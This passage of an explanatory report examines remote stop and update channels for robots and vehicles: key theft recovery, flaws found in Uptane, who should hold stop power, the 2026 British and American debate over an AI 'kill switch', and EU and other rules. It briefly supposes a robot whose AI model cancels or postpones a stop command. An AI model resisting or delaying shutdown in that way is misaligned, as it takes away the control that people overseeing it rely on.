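The limit on commands must also hold if an attacker takes over the server that sends them. If that server also counts the commands, the attacker can switch off the counting. A separate signing device could instead refuse to sign more than 20 stop commands an hour without a second person's key. For updates, the people with offline keys could sign a list of the robots in the first group. Every other robot would reject the update until the key holders signed a longer list that included it.

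### Recovering after someone steals a key

When a key is stolen, its owner has to make every robot stop trusting it. In The Update Framework (TUF), the holders of the root keys do this by signing a new list of trusted keys. If a thief has some root keys but fewer than the number required to sign, the remaining holders can replace the stolen ones the same way. If the thief has enough to sign, the specification advises assuming that the thief has installed malicious software on the devices, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

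Uptane's guidance for cars is that after a break-in at the Director, the carmaker should replace the online keys and consider calling every car in to a dealership. A visit lets mechanics inspect the cars for safety, and it is also needed because some of the weaker computers can't replace keys over the air. If someone steals a supplier's key, only cars with that supplier's software need a visit. If someone steals the carmaker's own keys to the Image repository, the carmaker should restore the repository from an offline backup and then update every car by hand.

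The reason for these visits is that a compromised computer may report that it has installed the new software while still running the attacker's. Special hardware that protects a computer's keys and measures the software it runs can reduce this problem, but many small controllers don't have it.

A company with 2,000 robots, about as many as Serve Robotics had at the end of 2025, might have ten technicians who can each inspect and update ten robots a day. Visiting the whole fleet would take them 20 working days. In the meantime, the company would probably want the robots to stand still. It could make them stop only if the stolen update keys did not also let the thief control the stop receivers. This is a strong practical reason to keep the stop and update channels separate.

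Makers can also prepare a robot for update problems before they sell it. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend giving a computer enough spare storage to keep its last working software while it downloads the next version, so that a corrupted download doesn't leave it unable to start. A robot that has been in storage for a year may have missed a change of keys, and needs a safe way to get the new ones.

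### Who uses these designs?

TUF is well established for ordinary software. In December 2019 it reached the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects, according to CNCF's *The Update Framework (TUF)*. Help Net Security's *The Update Framework graduates from the Linux Foundation’s Cloud Native Computing Foundation* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among TUF's users. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses a modified version of TUF, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

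Some users create their most important keys in public. The Python Software Foundation streamed its key ceremony live in October 2020, and Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, did the same in June 2021. According to The Update Framework's news page, no single organisation controls Sigstore's root keys. Outsiders can watch these ceremonies for mistakes, but they can't see how each person protects a key afterwards.

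The evidence for vehicles is less clear. Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* that many in the industry consider Uptane a de facto standard. In 2024, Lorch and colleagues reported that developers were building it into Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that Toyota, Ford, Mercedes and other carmakers use. Those companies' cars may not all use Uptane's checks.

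A product can also be compatible with Uptane but lack Uptane's main protection. One adopter on Uptane's own list removes the Uptane checks from its version, for customers who want TUF's security without the added complexity. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024), a literature review, found that many vehicle update approaches still had no protection against a return to old, vulnerable software.

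These frameworks have even less of a track record in robots. Uptane's standard says only that the design could be applied to drones and medical devices, and one adopter, Torizon, offers it for industrial machines. A robot maker can reuse the design but still has to build a separate emergency stop, because both frameworks protect updates, not emergency commands.

### What flaws have researchers found?

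Lorch and colleagues used automated reasoning to check version 2.1 of Uptane. They listed eight things that should never happen, such as a car installing outdated software, and nine assumptions about what an attacker controls, from nothing to several parts of the system. Their programs finished analyzing 69 of the 72 combinations.

The analysis found all five already known flaws and six new ones, which the body responsible for the standard acknowledged. The new flaws could let an attacker block a car's updates or make it install the wrong ones. Some attacks also required less access than earlier work had suggested. The analysis concentrated on the weaker computers that check only the Director's list, so it provides less evidence about computers that make the full check.

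One flaw in Uptane's documents was conflicting advice on whether a car that can't confirm the time should abandon an update or continue with the last time it knew. Engineers could have followed the documents carefully and still built cars with different weaknesses. Expiry dates work only if a computer knows the time, and many small computers in cars have no reliable clock. If the car continues with the last time it knew, an expired file can still look valid, and the car may stay on old software.

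A company can also introduce mistakes when it turns the design into a product. Hagen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Kirk and colleagues ran simulated attacks against Uptane's reference software. The software's defences worked, but some attacks became possible if a developer left out a protection such as the expiry check. A company that buys an update system should therefore test those checks on its own robots, for example by sending them an expired file.

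Hagen and colleagues, one of whom works at Volvo, analysed a different design for vehicles, UniSUF. They proved within a mathematical model that it keeps its keys secret and rejects altered or outdated software. In their model, an attacker can read, change and inject messages but can delay them only for a limited time. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who keeps a vehicle offline indefinitely. Such a vehicle can't receive software fixes, even if its maker keeps the keys secure.

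## Who should hold the power to stop a machine?

Good security can keep strangers out of a stop channel, but someone still has to decide who gets a key. If a delivery robot is about to hurt someone, it could be stopped by a bystander, its owner, its remote supervisor, its manufacturer or a government official. Each would sometimes be best placed to act, but giving all five a key that can halt the whole fleet would be a mistake, because every key that works alone is another one an attacker could steal.

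### The people nearest the machine

A bystander often sees the danger first and loses nothing if the robot stops. But if any bystander can stop a robot remotely, so can any prankster, as Poland's railways found with radio-stop. A button on the robot's body suits bystanders better, because it works only up close. If the robot is too dangerous to approach, they could call a number printed on its side and ask the operator to stop it. This depends on somebody answering, and one passenger in Wuhan needed more than 20 calls to get through.

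Police officers and firefighters have a stronger claim to a remote stop than other bystanders. A maker could give them a device that stops any robot within a few dozen metres and does nothing else. Thousands of people would have these devices, and some would lose them or lend them to friends. Security would therefore depend more on the short range than on keeping the devices' keys secret, since a thief could stop only nearby robots.

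The operator should usually hold the everyday remote stop, because its staff can look through the cameras, know what the robot is carrying, and can move or restart it afterwards. But the operator earns money only while its robots are working, so it may hire too few supervisors or discourage them from stopping a robot when they are unsure. Rules that assign duties to operators therefore matter as well as the technology.

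The owner of a household robot is also its operator and should be able to stop it from anywhere. With leased machines, or machines bought on credit, ownership is less clear. The Texas dealership's devices existed so that a lender could disable a car against the driver's wishes. A driver who needs the loan may have little choice but to agree, so a signed contract is weak evidence of consent.

### Farm machines that would not start

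A manufacturer can learn of a dangerous flaw from one accident and stop every machine that has it. But it usually can't see what a particular machine is doing, and it might use the power for its own purposes, such as pressuring a customer in a payment dispute. Its government could also force it to stop machines. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to send a stop command or a repair.

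In spring 2022, a remote lock helped the rightful owner of stolen farm machinery. Russian troops took 27 machines, worth almost $5 million in total, from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, that sells equipment made by the American manufacturer John Deere. They shipped some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but found that these would not work there. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, attributes this account to a Ukrainian businessman in the area. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, the dealer, Agrotek, disabled the stolen machines remotely and could also track them by GPS.

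DW, the German broadcaster, also relied on CNN's source, so the news reports all depend on one person's account. That account is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many machines the dealer locked or whether anyone later got them working.

The lock was easy to justify morally because the dealer was protecting its own stock from thieves. It was also fairly safe because the machines had already been unloaded and parked. If a dealer or an attacker locked a farmer's combine harvester during a dry week in August, the farmer could lose part of the crop. The command would be the same, so the machine can't distinguish a justified lock from an abusive one. Whether a lock is justified depends on who may send the command and whether the owner can quickly challenge it.

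### Buses in a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested how much access manufacturers had to buses they had sold. It took two electric buses to an isolated site inside a mountain, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had access to the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card.

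From this, Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop or disable the bus. It did not report that anyone had done so, even as a test. The buses' cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send out pictures. Separately, experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider fixed them. An outsider might therefore have been a danger to the buses even if Yutong meant no harm.

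Other accounts stated the result more strongly than Ruter did. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) began by saying that the test showed the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off, and gave Ruter's qualifier, "in theory", further down. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, says Ruter concluded that the buses were a national security risk.

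Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. It also said it stores its European vehicle data in Frankfurt.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "remote control" means, since Ruter did not claim that Yutong could steer a bus. But Ruter found a connection to the power system, and a promise about what updates contain doesn't remove it. Both accounts could be true if Yutong's limits are company policy. The risk depends on whether the bus itself would reject an update that the operator had not approved or that changed the power system.

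Ruter kept the buses and took control of the connection. All outside contact with the Yutong bus's critical functions goes through a single point, where Ruter can cut it off. Ruter can also delay incoming signals to inspect an update before the bus receives it. It was developing firewalls and planned stricter security requirements for future purchases. This is a good remedy because Ruter can still accept repairs from Yutong, but Yutong can no longer change a bus without Ruter having a chance to inspect the change. The drawbacks are that urgent security fixes may arrive later and that Ruter needs staff who can tell a good update from a bad one.

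Ruter warned that buses will become harder to isolate from outside connections. It compared the current buses' functions with those of a 2016 car, and expects later generations to have more closely connected systems. A self-driving bus might need its outside connection to work at all.

### The case against any built-in switch

Nvidia, whose chips run most advanced AI, argues that nobody should have a built-in way to disable them. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) reports that the company published its case in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks. Some policymakers wanted hardware controls that could disable chips remotely. Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might avoid a chip that another country could switch off.

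Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues mainly that a kill switch is a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers so that one weakness can't bring down a whole system, but anyone who gets control of a kill switch can disable every chip that has it, including those in medical scanners, air traffic systems and self-driving cars. If the switch is part of the hardware, the maker may also be unable to repair a flaw in it. Nvidia compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

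Cryptographers had made a similar argument against giving governments access to encrypted messages. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper Chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow by two federal agencies. Each agency was supposed to store half of every key, so that neither could listen alone. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The chip would therefore have exposed honest users to the risk of stolen keys, even though a skilled criminal could have avoided being overheard.

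In 2015, fifteen cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, renewed the argument in *Keys Under Doormats*. They warned that government access would make systems more complicated, and so more likely to have flaws, and would gather valuable keys in places attackers would target. They also asked what would happen when a product was sold in many countries and each government wanted access.

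Suppose a maker sells a robot in 30 countries and gives each government a key that can halt every unit in the world. If each key has an independent 1% chance per year of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen in a given year is about 26%. Keys that work only on robots registered in one country would limit what a thief could do. But a government could still halt foreign companies' robots during a trade dispute.

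### Why a robot's stop is different

The most practical reply is that many makers already have this power. A company that can replace a robot's software can write an update that stops it, so banning the stop function would not protect the owner from the company. Yutong could access the bus through a system for updates and diagnostics, and Ruter did not report finding a dedicated kill switch. This reply is weaker for a machine like the VDL bus, which can't receive updates over the air. Adding a remote stop to that bus would give attackers a new connection to try.

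Another reply is that a disclosed and limited stop differs from a hidden one. Nvidia partly accepts this. It does not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls them, and it supports software updates made with the user's knowledge and consent. Its parking brake example also depends mostly on who holds the remote control. Few people would object if the driver held it, although someone might still steal it.

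A machine that nobody can reach remotely also has risks. If a maker discovers that a household robot sometimes fails to notice small children, it needs to stop the robots before it can repair them. Without a remote link, it has to find every owner, including people who bought second-hand, and persuade them to act. Most pacemaker patients did not get Abbott's update at first, even though they had regular clinic visits. The problem is much smaller for buses that return to a depot every night, so Ruter loses little by having mechanics update some of them by hand.

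The comparison with encryption fails because someone who steals a decryption key can read years of private messages without anyone noticing, and that exposure can't be undone. When somebody wrongly stops a robot, the operator usually notices at once and can restart it, so the harm is temporary if the robot stopped somewhere safe.

Giving outsiders access to encrypted messages also adds a party that the people communicating want to keep out. A robot's operator already gives it commands, so letting the operator stop it adds no new party. A government with its own shutdown key would be a new party, and much of the cryptographers' objection would apply again.

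Chips also differ from robots in that a chip cannot detect whether it is running a video game or steering a car. Disabling the chip in a self-driving car at 100 kilometres per hour might remove the computer that could have brought the car to the roadside. Nvidia is therefore right that a switch in the chip would be a poor way to stop a vehicle. A stop function designed for the whole vehicle can use the brakes and steering before shutting down the computer.

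However, Nvidia's warning about flaws that the maker can't repair partly applies to a stop-only receiver that accepts no remote updates. Such a flaw could let someone halt thousands of robots, so a stop command should be limited in how many robots it can reach as well as in what it can do, and fleet commands should require a second person's approval.

### The "kill switch" debate of 2026

Politicians in Britain and the United States argued in 2026 about a government "kill switch" for AI, but they mostly meant data centres and AI models, not robots. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" more broadly, to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development around the world. Someone could support an Off Switch of this kind and still oppose a remote stop in every delivery robot, or the reverse.

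The British proposal came from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who told other MPs in June that the UK lacked the "sovereign capability to pull the plug" in an AI emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Eleven MPs from several parties supported his amendment to a cybersecurity bill, as did Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

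UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need equipment to carry out the order and secure channels to receive it, and they would have to practise regularly. Before restarting, they would also have to report on what went wrong.

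In most cases the minister would give the order and the data centre's staff would carry it out. The government could turn systems off itself if it believed an operator was breaking the rules, and the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation. This division is sensible and would suit robots too. A government can order a company to halt its fleet without holding a key of its own, as long as the company obeys and can be reached quickly. An attacker would then have to deceive or break into the company, which already has to guard its own stop channel. An attacker could still forge an order, so staff need a reliable way to check who sent it.

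In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, reports that the refusal made the proposal unlikely to become law but did not end its passage through Parliament. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that cutting off access in an emergency would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

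That objection is strong against a British switch for AI models, because an attack can come from a data centre abroad. But it doesn't fully answer Sobel's proposal, which was partly about attacks that start from data centres in Britain. It has very little force against a remote stop for robots, because safely stopping the motors of a dangerous robot in Leeds protects people there even if the same model keeps running in California.

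American politicians were divided as well. Wintermeier (2026), in *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act in Congress and an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom. President Trump opposed the idea as unnecessary regulation, and by late October no national rule included a kill switch. Wintermeier also objects to the term itself, because no single switch controls all the equipment that advanced AI depends on, and talk of a switch can distract people from deciding who is responsible for using it. Robots avoid much of the technical problem because each one has its motors in one place. It must still be clear who is responsible for stopping a robot, since a button is of little use if the supervisor, the maker and the police each expect someone else to press it.

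British ministers continued to promise human control after the refusal. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country must build machines that leave human beings in charge, but that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to act like an island (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). A week later the government proposed its own amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised the clause for giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection can reveal a danger early, but it can't stop a system that is already causing harm.

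On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four safeguards he wants countries to adopt. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and "step in". He did not announce a shutdown power. His position is consistent with the September refusal if other countries agree to common standards, but somebody must still have the means to step in. The government could require those means for robots on British streets without waiting for an international agreement.

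A shutdown switch for data centres could also stop robots by accident. Sobel's amendment defines AI broadly enough to include systems that influence a physical environment, so a minister could shut down a data centre that thousands of robots rely on. Robots with enough onboard computing power might keep working, but others might stop where they were. Decisions made abroad could also stop robots. After the US Commerce Department restricted access to some AI models in June 2026, researchers at the University of Surrey warned of a "foreign kill switch" and recommended running advanced AI locally. Their paper was about AI models, but a robot that needs a remote model to cross a road is vulnerable in the same way. Before anyone gets the power to shut down a data centre, they should know which machines depend on it and what those machines will do if it shuts down.

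## What do the rules for robots and vehicles require?

By December 2026 the European Union had adopted detailed rules on stopping robots and protecting them from attackers, but most did not apply yet. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is the most complete because it covers both stopping and protection, while most of the other rules concentrate on one. None of the rules clearly requires testing whether a machine still stops during an attack.

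### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for most machines with powered moving parts. It binds manufacturers directly, without needing national laws, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. It applies from 20 January 2027. The 2006 directive it replaces ends that day, but machines already on the market can stay on sale, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The directive already requires emergency stops, but the regulation adds an explicit duty to withstand malicious attacks.

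The regulation excludes cars and lorries, most aircraft, machines specially designed for military or police use, and many household appliances. A pavement delivery robot probably counts as machinery, because it moves under its own power but isn't a motor vehicle that needs road approval. Robotaxis and drones follow other rules. Perlo and colleagues report that Britain requires a drone to be able to land safely if it loses communication or a system fails.

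The safety requirements in Annex III of the regulation are mandatory, but if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet one fully, the machine only has to come as close as possible to meeting it. Makers of humanoids may need this exception, since nobody has yet shown how to stop a balancing robot safely in every posture.

### An emergency stop that may not cover the wheels

Annex III requires an emergency stop that is easy to see, quick to reach and works in every operating mode. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A robot whose AI model could cancel or postpone the command would break this rule.

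However, the section on stopping does not apply to what Annex III calls the travelling function. If a delivery robot has an arm, the emergency stop rules cover the arm but not the wheels.

Separate rules for travel require that a driver be able to slow and stop the machine, and that it have an independent emergency control where safety requires one. The "driver" may be walking beside the machine or steering it by remote control, but an autonomous robot has no driver most of the time. It must work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or do both. A pavement robot can't be enclosed, so the legal protection for pedestrians depends mainly on its sensors, with a remote supervisor as backup.

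A manufacturer might therefore conclude that the robot doesn't need a button for bystanders to stop its wheels. The general duty to assess and reduce risks could still lead the manufacturer to add one, and it should, because a bystander may be the only person who notices that the sensors have failed.

### What a remote supervisor may do

The regulation defines supervision of autonomous mobile machinery as "remote non permanent surveillance", so one person may watch many robots, as operators in Seoul do. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need attention. This works when a robot detects that it is stuck, but not when it misinterprets a crowd and detects no danger.

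Annex III allows the supervisor only three commands (stop, start and move to safety), and only while the supervisor can see the machine, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. These conditions are sensible for starting a robot, but they also apply to stopping it. Read literally, they would require the machine to ignore the supervisor's stop command when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor has most reason to send it. An attacker could then disable the remote stop by blocking the video.

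On a better reading, the machine is not allowed to operate unless the supervisory function is active, so a robot could treat the loss of video as the end of supervision and bring itself to a safe place without a command from the supervisor. But a manufacturer shouldn't have to combine two clauses to work this out. It would be simpler to let the supervisor send a stop command at any time.

Because the supervisory function can't carry new software or a new speed limit, a maker who wants to correct robots remotely has to provide another function for that. This side effect is useful, but it is weaker than separating a stop channel from an update channel. Annex III doesn't require the two functions to have separate keys or hardware, so an attacker might still get both by stealing one password.

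### Protection against corruption

In Annex III, "corruption" means accidental or deliberate changes to a machine's software, data or connecting hardware. The manufacturer must identify and "adequately" protect the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Where appropriate, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

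More attacks become foreseeable as researchers publish their findings. After the disclosures about Unitree, a manufacturer could hardly claim that an attack through a Bluetooth key shared by all its robots was unforeseeable.

Remote-controlled mobile machines have stricter rules. They must respond only to the intended control units, and a remote control must affect only the machine and functions in question. The 267 robotic lawnmowers that researchers could command with the same login details would probably fail this test. A deliberate fleet command is harder to judge. A company that stops 1,000 robots together could argue that all of them are "in question", but each robot should still check that the command was meant for it.

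The duty to withstand attacks covers only those that lead to a hazardous situation. It applies if an attack strands a delivery robot on a crossing, but probably not if the attack keeps the robot parked on an empty pavement for a week, because the owner loses money but nobody is in danger. This is a reasonable limit for a safety law, but owners can't rely on the regulation to prevent every wrongful stop.

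Annex III also leaves the method to the manufacturer. It does not mention signatures, expiry dates or stolen keys, all of which the FDA discusses in its advice on medical devices. European standards will have to supply those details.

### What does it mean to correct a machine "at all times"?

A clause in Annex III covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. It must be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine to maintain its inherent safety. Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting a robot means adjusting its actions in real time, sending it new models over the air, or something else. They also ask whether the corrections would come from users, the government, or a private body delegated to make them, perhaps one that itself uses AI.

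Live intervention fits the words "at all times" best, because a later correction can't stop a robot that is about to drop a box on someone. But if the clause required a person to be able to adjust every movement remotely, every network outage would be a violation. That requirement would also be hard to reconcile with the limits on what a remote supervisor may do.

Remote updates fit the purpose of the clause better. Annex III uses "inherently safe" to describe the design of a machine, which manufacturers must improve before they turn to guards or warnings. Maintaining inherent safety therefore suggests repairing the design, for example by replacing a model that fails to detect small children. But an update can't be possible at every moment. The robot may be in a lift without a signal, and nobody should replace a humanoid's balance software while it is carrying something downstairs.

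A technician with a cable could also correct the machine. The clause does not mention a communication link, so a manufacturer might comply by giving every robot a well-protected service port. Patients similarly had to visit a clinic to receive Abbott's pacemaker update. Correcting robots this way is manageable for 50 robots in one warehouse, but slow for thousands of household robots that owners have resold.

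The most sensible reading is probably that the machine must remain correctable throughout its life, by any safe route, and that the stop function deals with immediate danger. Under this reading, a manufacturer would not have to keep an update channel permanently open. Requiring one would be a mistake, because an attacker could use it to reprogram the machine.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to design a correctable machine, but the clause does not oblige anyone to correct it. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, its robots might remain correctable in principle while nobody has the keys needed to sign new software. A government could require manufacturers to deposit those keys with a trusted body, but that body would become a target for thieves.

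It is also unclear which machines the clause covers. A robot that keeps learning while it works clearly has self-evolving behaviour. A robot whose maker trained its model beforehand and then froze it is harder to classify, although it may be just as unpredictable. The European Commission's guide to Annex III could settle this, but according to IBF Solutions, it exists only as draft chapters that may still change.

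### Who checks the machine, and who sees its records?

According to EU-OSHA, the regulation requires an outside assessment only for machines in high-risk categories. Makers of most other machines may assess their own products, so the testing by outside evaluators that Perlo and colleagues describe applies only to some products. The high-risk categories include machines that use self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, so the uncertainty about frozen models also affects which machines need an outside assessment.

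Users should also be able to test safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer has to supply any special equipment they need to do so. For a remote stop, the operator could halt a robot each month and measure the delay. Annex III does not require users to run such tests, or to repeat them while someone jams the link.

A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. It must be able to log new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions made by its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year. These records could help to distinguish an attack from a fault. But the two retention rules exist only to let a manufacturer demonstrate compliance to a national authority that gives reasons for its request. They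 don't give an injured pedestrian or the robot's owner a right to see the data.

The one-year rule is compatible with the EU's AI Act, which requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A company that keeps the data for a year satisfies both, although Perlo and colleagues call the two rules contradictory. A court case about an injury could easily last more than a year, so the data may still be needed after that.

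### The AI Act's stop button

The AI Act also binds companies directly. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In DATUREX's copy of the law, overseers must be able to override a system's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state condition suits robots because it lets a humanoid sit down before it loses power. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses.

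Neither article applies to robots yet, and for most robots neither will apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for AI in the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists separately apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of the act where only a few provisions apply, and Articles 14 and 15 do not. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

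Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the result a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so its emergency brake never engages. The driver gets no warning and no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure.

Their concern is justified, but the postponement accounts for most of the gap, because the high-risk rules would not have applied before August 2028 even if machinery had stayed where it was. In the meantime, the forklift's maker will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on safe control systems from January 2027. The move matters more if the Commission is late or adds weak requirements, since the AI Act's own articles would no longer cover what was missing. EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, also expects the effect to depend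 on what the Commission writes.

Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. This gives careful companies something to follow, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

The Omnibus also changed what counts as a "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI intended solely for convenience or automation does not perform a safety function. The model that steers a delivery robot should still qualify, even if its manufacturer describes it as mere automation, because its failure could injure someone. A stop receiver without any AI would not be an AI system, so its security depends on other laws.

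### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, covers most products with software and a data connection. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its design requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027, so for most of that year the Machinery Regulation will be the main EU law that protects a robot's safety functions against attack.

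The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to control access to a product and protect its commands and programs from unauthorised changes. They must also keep its essential functions available, including during attacks that flood it with traffic, and provide security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer's server counts as part of the product if the product needs it to perform a function, so the rules would cover cloud services like the ones that exposed Shark's vacuums and Unitree's humanoid.

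The act does not require a stop function, so a robot that nobody can stop remotely could comply. If a robot has a remote stop, the manufacturer should treat it as an essential function and keep it available during an attack. It would be safer if the law said this explicitly, because a company might otherwise treat only delivery as the essential function of a delivery robot.

The reporting duty may gradually improve the poor data on attacks against robots. Companies report to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public, so outsiders will benefit only if those bodies publish totals.

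### Cars and robotaxis

Two United Nations regulations cover the security of road vehicles. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test its protections before approval. Regulation 156 sets similar requirements for software updates, which the carmaker must protect against tampering. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules are binding only in countries that apply them. The EU made them compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

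Neither regulation requires anyone to be able to stop a car remotely. This is right for an ordinary car, because the driver has a brake pedal and a remote stop would mainly help attackers. A robotaxi has no driver, so who can stop it is a matter for the rules on automated driving, and different specialists may assess compliance with those rules.

California's rules focus on contact between emergency workers and the company. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies with driverless cars to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and to fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message" that marks an area on a map. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes of the message.

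This instruction is often better than a stop. Firefighters at a burning building want the cars to leave, and a robotaxi that stops in front of a hydrant is in their way. The company also keeps control of its cars, so California doesn't have to give thousands of officials a key that works on every vehicle.

But an impostor who convinced the company that a message came from the police could clear cars from a district or send them into crowded streets nearby. The two-minute limit leaves the company little time to check. It therefore needs to agree with the emergency services in advance on how to verify their messages, for example through accounts that only dispatch centres can use.

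California also requires companies that offer driverless services to self-certify that their cars meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands. This certification provides little evidence about whether the voice link and the emergency messages would still work during an outage like the one that stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan.

### China's standard system

China's 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence is a national plan for writing standards. Shaoshan Liu's *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) says it sets priorities in six areas but doesn't require companies to report regularly where they use robots or how this affects workers. The plan alone doesn't require manufacturers to fit an emergency stop. That would take a mandatory standard or another law.

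It may still become important, because the standards that follow could affect robots sold around the world. A requirement for a separate key in every robot, for example, would also help Unitree's foreign customers. China has already gone further for automated cars, with the draft mandatory standard on what a car should do when communication becomes unstable.

### What nobody has to test

The table compares the rules as they stood in December 2026.

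| Rule and date of application | Must the machine be stoppable? | Must the stop be secure? | Must someone test the two together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Yes, with special rules for travel and remote supervision | Yes, against foreseeable attacks that create a hazard | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk AI, but not directly for machinery | Yes, as part of the AI system | Not expressly |
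| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | No | Yes, if the product has one | No, security tests only |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156, in the EU for all new vehicles since July 2024 | No | Yes, if the vehicle has one | No, but makers must test security before approval |
| California's driverless vehicle rules, emergency contact since 1 July 2026 | The company must be reachable and must redirect cars on request | Partly, through the company's own certification | No |
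| China's standard system, published in 2026 | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |

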